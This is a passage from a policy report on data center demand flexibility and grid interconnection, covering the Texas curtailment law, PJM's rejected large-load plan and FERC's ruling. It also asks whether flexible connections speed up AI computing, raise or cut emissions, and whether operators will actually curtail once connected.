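If supply is still short, ERCOT orders load shed. The utility can then cut some or all of the remaining 80 MW, and the data center has to shut down whatever its generators can't support. If the company had sold ERCOT a 50 MW reduction, it would have received payment and at least a day's notice for that part, but no payment under SB 6 for the later, compulsory cuts.

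### PJM's 2025 proposal

In the summer of 2025, PJM proposed a category called "non-capacity-backed load" for data centers and other loads above 50 MW. These customers would avoid paying for capacity in the auction if they agreed to limit their power use during shortages. PJM hoped for volunteers but would assign loads to the category if too few came forward. It would curtail loads in this category before calling on conventional demand response.

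Latitude Media reported that Amazon, Microsoft and the power producer Constellation objected, particularly to the compulsory part. Norris, then still at Duke, complained instead that "there was no defined path to faster interconnection." He contrasted this with SPP's proposed 90-day process. A data center in PJM would have taken on the risk of curtailment without knowing whether it would open any sooner.

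Norris still gave PJM credit for proposing something that few companies would like, and said the operator was in a "serious bind." He also counted nearly 20 responses, including Google's and Amazon's, that supported modernizing demand response. Google complained that the existing program didn't necessarily limit how much PJM could curtail a load. Norris wanted to trade "bounded flexibility for accelerated interconnection," so that a load would accept cuts up to an agreed limit in return for an earlier connection.

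### The 2026 plan and FERC's rejection

PJM returned to compulsory curtailment in 2026 under the name "connect and manage." Its members preferred a voluntary registry to match large loads with new generation, but the board decided that the registry would not sufficiently assure that the shortage was covered, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. On August 13, PJM asked FERC to approve a compulsory plan, now called Interim Resource Adequacy Service.

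The plan covered new loads of at least 50 MW that didn't bring enough new capacity to meet their needs. In its July summary, PJM (2026) limited the service to loads it couldn't supply under its usual reliability standard, which allows about one shortage in ten years. From June 2027, PJM would tell utilities to prepare for cuts when supplies ran low, then instruct them to reduce these loads before it used its existing demand response. The plants that had been serving those data centers could then serve other customers (PJM, *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal*, 2026). PJM also proposed to pay large-load customers for curtailment.

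A data center could avoid this treatment by building or contracting for new capacity. Otherwise, from the 2029/30 delivery year onward, PJM would leave the data center's demand out of its capacity auctions and buy no capacity to meet it. That would protect existing customers from higher auction prices. But unless the data centers' owners or someone else paid for new plants, the shortage could continue and the same data centers would keep facing cuts.

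According to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, data centers would benefit by being able to start service before securing capacity for all their demand. That could help a site that would otherwise have to wait for new power plants, but not one waiting for a transformer or a new line. A July letter from the board of PJM (2026) states that the proposal doesn't address connection to the grid. PJM's members had approved separate work on connecting flexible loads before upgrades were complete, which could provide the speed Norris had asked for, but PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026) lists the timing of that work as still under review.

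FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, mainly because several provisions appeared to place duties directly on data centers, most of which are retail customers. In a passage Gayed quoted, FERC objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." Howland reported that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory. FERC accepted only the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such loads. It did not decide that compulsory curtailment is bad policy, and PJM can file a new version.

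SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes that the decision leaves the question largely to the states. Texas could impose its duty because the state regulates both retail service and ERCOT's grid. In PJM's region, each state would have to act for its own customers. A state that acted alone would curtail its data centers partly to benefit neighbors without such a duty, since they share the same power plants.

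PJM's November filing addresses the connection process instead. A voluntary trade and a duty could still work together, as they do in SPP's conditional service, where a load that chooses to start early must accept cuts. The Texas law, PJM's rejected plan and Norris's proposal differ as follows:

| | Texas duty | PJM's rejected plan | Norris's trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The legislature, for nearly all new loads at transmission voltage | PJM, for new loads of 50 MW or more without enough new capacity | The data center, which can keep firm service and wait |
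| What triggers a cut | Load shed, or an earlier emergency order if the site is over 75 MW and has backup for at least half its demand | Low supplies, before PJM uses existing demand response | Strain on local lines or the wider power system |
| How often it comes | Only in grid emergencies | Whenever supplies run low enough, so more often if the shortage grows | About 85 hours a year in the Duke study's case with the least curtailment |
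| What the load receives | Ordinary service, with no payment for compulsory cuts | Service without its own new capacity, and payment for cuts | An earlier connection |

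## Does flexibility ease the growth of AI computing or accelerate it?

Norris's trade offers data centers an earlier connection, which would seem to speed up AI, but in his testimony he also presents it as a way to build less power infrastructure. Both can be true, because a flexible connection can have three effects. Computing that a company would have built anyway can start sooner. The country can end up with more computing in total, because some projects go ahead that a slow grid would have stopped. Or utilities can supply the same computing with fewer new power plants and lines.

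Suppose a company plans a 1 GW campus that would get firm service in 2031 but can connect in 2028 if it accepts curtailment. Connecting early gives it three more years of operation, or about 26 million MWh, even if the country has the same data centers in 2031 either way. Curtailing 0.25% of its energy, the lowest rate in the Duke study, would take away less than three days of full operation over those three years. Total computing after 2031 is higher only if the early start leads to more building, for example because the revenue pays for a second campus. The worldwide gain before 2031 may be smaller than the campus's own, since the company might otherwise have run the same chips somewhere else.

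Utilities tend to emphasize the savings. Indiana Michigan Power expects its agreement with Google to reduce its long-term generation needs, according to Enlit World's *Google inks demand response deal with Midwest US utility*. These savings shrink as more flexible sites share the same spare capacity. Evolved Energy Research, which models energy systems, found that each additional flexible data center can raise energy costs for all of them. Savings can also enable more growth, because a gas turbine that one utility no longer needs is available for another data center.

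### Cheaper growth and faster growth

The argument that flexibility eases growth rests largely on uncertainty about demand. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that raised doubts about how much computing AI would need. Norris told Congress that flexible loads offered a hedge, because utilities could serve near-term growth without committing early to large plants. If demand then fell short, households would have fewer idle plants to pay for. John Dabiri, a Caltech professor who co-wrote a 2024 advisory report for DOE on powering AI, told Wittenberg (2026), in *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster*, that utilities feared such a shortfall.

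Norris compared the grid's headroom to four or five Project Stargates, and filling it would mean very fast growth. He put each project at 15 to 25 GW, and all of them together at more than $2 trillion in data center investment. He took the size from an article by Varun Sivaram, the founder of Emerald AI, a startup that sells software for adjusting data centers' power use. The real project is smaller so far. *AI energy use*, a summary page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts Stargate's US sites at just over 9 GW by 2029, with 0.3 GW running in April 2026. Norris was describing how much room he sees on the grid, not forecasting that companies will fill it.

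The Institute for Progress openly wants to accelerate the growth of AI computing. Its *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that US power demand may have to grow by more than 100 GW by 2030 to keep most AI data centers in the country. Flexible connections would let the next large clusters open in the United States instead of in countries with more available electricity. On that account, some of the US growth would be computing that would otherwise have been built abroad, so the US total would rise by more than the world total.

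IFP would give data centers the faster path only if they meet strict security standards. An attacker who took over a site's load controls could destabilize the grid by repeatedly starting and stopping gigawatts of computing. IFP points to an accident in July 2024, when a fault on a transmission line caused data centers to drop about 1,500 MW at once. Flexibility makes the risk of an attack more pressing because it depends on software that can change a site's demand quickly.

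Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*, combines the two cases. He cites an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that each 10% gain in the grid's utilization lowers electricity rates by about 3.4%, and he writes that faster connections would help the United States compete with China in AI. His essay announced the AI Energy Management Alliance, whose 18 members include Google, NVIDIA, Anthropic and the utility National Grid. The alliance is asking officials for "faster and larger" grid connections for flexible sites, so it wants to add more computing as well as add it sooner, and its members would profit from both.

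### Objections to faster growth

Local opponents usually object to the data center itself. Legalectric's *Data Center EASs under scrutiny* (2026), a post on a Minnesota blog, urges residents to comment on two planned Google data centers because of the possible cost to other customers and effects on water. One of the two utilities involved, Minnesota Power, has a contract with Google that includes curtailment. Cutting demand for a few dozen hours a year can lower the cost of meeting peak demand, but it hardly changes how much water a site uses.

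Some places have gone further and stopped data center construction. Flexibility can't speed up construction there while the moratorium lasts. Plaintiffs are now arguing in court that such moratoriums are unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline that the newsletter Faster, Please! listed.

The objection based on AI risk concerns the three gigawatt-years. If more computing lets companies train more capable models, starting earlier leaves less time for safety research and regulation. Curtailment itself doesn't raise this concern, so someone who wants AI to slow down could consistently support the Texas duty, which makes data centers curtail without connecting them sooner, and oppose Norris's trade.

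Climate objections depend on what powers the extra computing, and on what the developer would have done without the faster connection.

### Is power what limits AI computing?

AI computing needs both chips and powered space, so whichever is scarcer limits how much can operate. If manufacturers deliver chips for 10 GW in a year and the industry has powered space for 9 GW, flexible connections that open another 3 GW of space add only 1 GW of computing, and the other 2 GW of space stays empty until more chips arrive.

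There is good evidence that power has been scarcer than AI chips for some companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it was more accurate to call the company short on power than short on chips, according to the ruima newsletter. The magazine Works in Progress also describes electricity as the main bottleneck, but attributes this to the process of connecting to the grid rather than a shortage of energy. The median wait for a new power plant to connect rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

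Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) takes the opposing side and forecasts that power will add months, not years, to construction times. In leading data centers the chips cost about ten times as much as the power, so companies can afford expensive electricity if it comes quickly. The forecast partly assumes an answer to this section's question, because it counts flexible demand among the ways companies will get around grid constraints. The paper counts on flexible demand for tens of gigawatts, but raises concerns about relying on something so new at a scale near 100 GW.

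Chip production is also limited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, as the scarcest component. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. If so, faster grid connections before 2028 can't increase the number of chips made, so they will mostly affect where chips run and how long they sit in storage.

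Opinions differ on whether capital is the primary bottleneck. The Information says it is, and quotes an estimate by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion for a gigawatt of capacity. But for a company in Anthropic's position, money was easier to find than a site with power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's computing, much of it before the company's revenue surged in 2026. About $15 billion of that was for five data center sites, and the report describes large power connections and finished interconnection work as scarce assets that the developers brought to the deal.

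That may not hold for long. Epoch AI also notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing computing hardware faster would require dramatic changes in the economy. Flexibility therefore seems more likely to bring computing online sooner than to raise the eventual total. Construction time limits how much sooner, because a grid connection that is ready before the building doesn't speed anything up. The developer Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 GW in Abilene, Texas, two years after construction began, while Epoch AI estimates a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion campus.

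### If the grid is slow, developers can burn gas

The campus example assumes that the company would otherwise wait until 2031, but many developers don't wait. Elon Musk's company xAI rented gas turbines to run its data center before it had a grid connection, and installed some before it had permits. Epoch AI reports that smaller turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for larger, more efficient plants. In a handful of cases the smaller ones cost over 50% more, which matters little to a company paying ten times as much for chips.

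If the campus could open on its own turbines in 2029, connecting to the grid in 2028 gains one gigawatt-year instead of three. The larger difference might then be in fuel and equipment. A campus that generates its own power burns gas nearly every hour, while a flexible campus runs its generators only when the grid is strained. Sivaram argues that private plants also raise costs for everyone else, because they compete with utilities for the same turbines and transformers. He sells the alternative, but the shortage is real. Norris told Congress in March 2025 that the wait for gas turbines had reportedly reached four years.

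Turbine manufacturers are expanding. Epoch AI reports that GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of turbines a year by 2028 and Siemens more than 30 GW, though only part of that will go to US data centers. As turbines become easier to get, a slow grid holds back AI less, and a flexible connection accelerates it less. People who hope the interconnection queue will slow AI are relying on a turbine shortage that manufacturers are working to end.

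### Will operators curtail once they are connected?

At the revenue Brancucci and colleagues assumed for their PJM sites, opening the 1 GW campus three years early brings in $24 billion. Curtailing 0.25% of its energy costs about $20 million a year if the work is lost rather than postponed. But the operator gets the early connection before it has to make any cuts. After that, each cut only costs it money, and an operator who expects a small penalty for not curtailing has a reason to keep computing.

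The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, says the fundamental barrier is operators' willingness, because an interruption can damage relationships with customers who are worth far more than any payment for flexibility. Tom Wilson of EPRI told Wittenberg that large technology companies are interested because flexibility "can get them connected months to years faster." Together, these views suggest that companies will readily sign up and that regulators should worry about whether they then reduce their power use when required, which makes automatic limits and remote switches like those in SPP's rules important.

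Google has gone furthest in signing demand response contracts. In *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, Terrell (2026) announced that the company had put 1 GW of demand response into long-term contracts with utilities. He names Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Google can limit or move part of its machine learning work when these utilities need it to use less power. Terrell, who runs the advanced energy team that Norris joined, concedes that each data center's flexibility is limited and that demand response will be available only at certain locations.

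The gigawatt is Google's own count of the demand it has made available for reduction, not a measured reduction. Google won't disclose the exact terms, according to Wittenberg, so outsiders can't tell how many hours a year a utility may ask for cuts or what happens if Google refuses. Google has reduced demand at least once, at an Oklahoma data center during Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, when the Grand River Dam Authority, a public utility, asked it to.

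The measured evidence comes from trials, including the London demonstration and the field experiments described earlier. Sivaram counts six demonstrations by Emerald AI and NVIDIA. The two companies and the data center owner Digital Realty planned to open a flexible site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia by the end of 2026, which would be a much harder test than the London demonstration, which used 96 chips. The trials show that the equipment can respond to requests, but they provide less evidence about whether a company will let it respond repeatedly during a hot summer, when paying customers are waiting.

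Earlier programs give some reason for doubt. Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* (2026) compares flexible data centers with FERC's Order 2222, which opened wholesale markets to groups of small resources such as home batteries. FERC expected grid operators to comply within 270 days, but some will take a decade. The consultancy also warns that planners may get less flexibility than they procure. Trabish's *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (2026) reports that utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating guidelines as of June 2026.

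### Does flexibility cut emissions?

In 2020, Google built software to run computing when local grids had plenty of renewable power. Its contracts now rely on that software to get connections sooner. Terrell told Wittenberg that these arrangements are a "bridge" that lets utilities delay new fossil fuel plants while they look for carbon-free ones.

The most detailed test of that idea is a model by three MIT researchers. Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, simulated the power systems of Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the West in 2030. Their model chooses which plants to build, close and run at the lowest total cost. They let data centers move up to a fifth of their demand by between 1 and 24 hours, and compared the results with data centers that draw constant power. The published version, Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026), in *Flexible data centers reduce power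 system costs but can increase emissions*, added tests of different policies and prices. With the most flexibility the model allows, the results are:

| Region | Wind and solar share of generation | CO2 added by data center growth | Change in CO2 from flexibility | Change in system cost from flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 54% | +58% | −38.5% | −5.3% |
| Mid-Atlantic | 22% | +20% | +4.2% | −4.6% |
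| West | 33% | +24% | −1.8% | −2.8% |

The study's text reports emissions rising by up to 3% in both the Mid-Atlantic and the West, which doesn't match the detailed results that this report uses. Both show Texas benefiting most and emissions rising in the Mid-Atlantic.

Flexible demand increases the use of whatever power is cheap in off-peak hours. In Texas that is mostly wind, so in the model the state adds more wind and closes coal plants, and emissions end up slightly lower than they would be without data center growth. In the Mid-Atlantic the computing first moves into sunny and windy hours, but once it has used up that power, it moves to hours when coal plants have spare capacity. The remaining coal plants run at 59% of capacity on average instead of 50%.

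The Texas result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. When Senga and colleagues kept coal plants from closing in their model, flexibility cut emissions there by only 3.3%, and when they made wind and solar 30% more expensive, it raised emissions by up to 5%. A carbon price of $10 a ton turned the Mid-Atlantic's increase into a 4.1% reduction. They also assumed that moving work costs nothing and that companies can build as many plants as they like by 2030, which is far from what developers face now.

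Mazumder and Sang (2026), in *System-Level Impacts of Flexible Data Center Load Scheduling*, found more favorable effects on a standard 2,000-node test grid. Moving jobs that could wait reduced greenhouse gases, toxic emissions and congestion on the lines. This is compatible with the MIT finding because, in their simulation, electricity was usually cheap in the hours with the most renewable power.

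Both studies model computing that shifts from hour to hour throughout the year, whereas Norris proposes brief cuts at peak demand. They also hold the amount of computing fixed, so they leave out the emissions from starting early. If grid power emits 0.4 tons of CO2 per MWh, opening the campus in 2028 instead of 2031 accounts for about 10 million tons over those three years. If the company would otherwise have waited, nearly all of that is additional, except for the emissions from powering the same chips elsewhere. If it would otherwise have run the campus on its own gas turbines, connecting to the grid could lower emissions, depending on which power plants meet the added demand.
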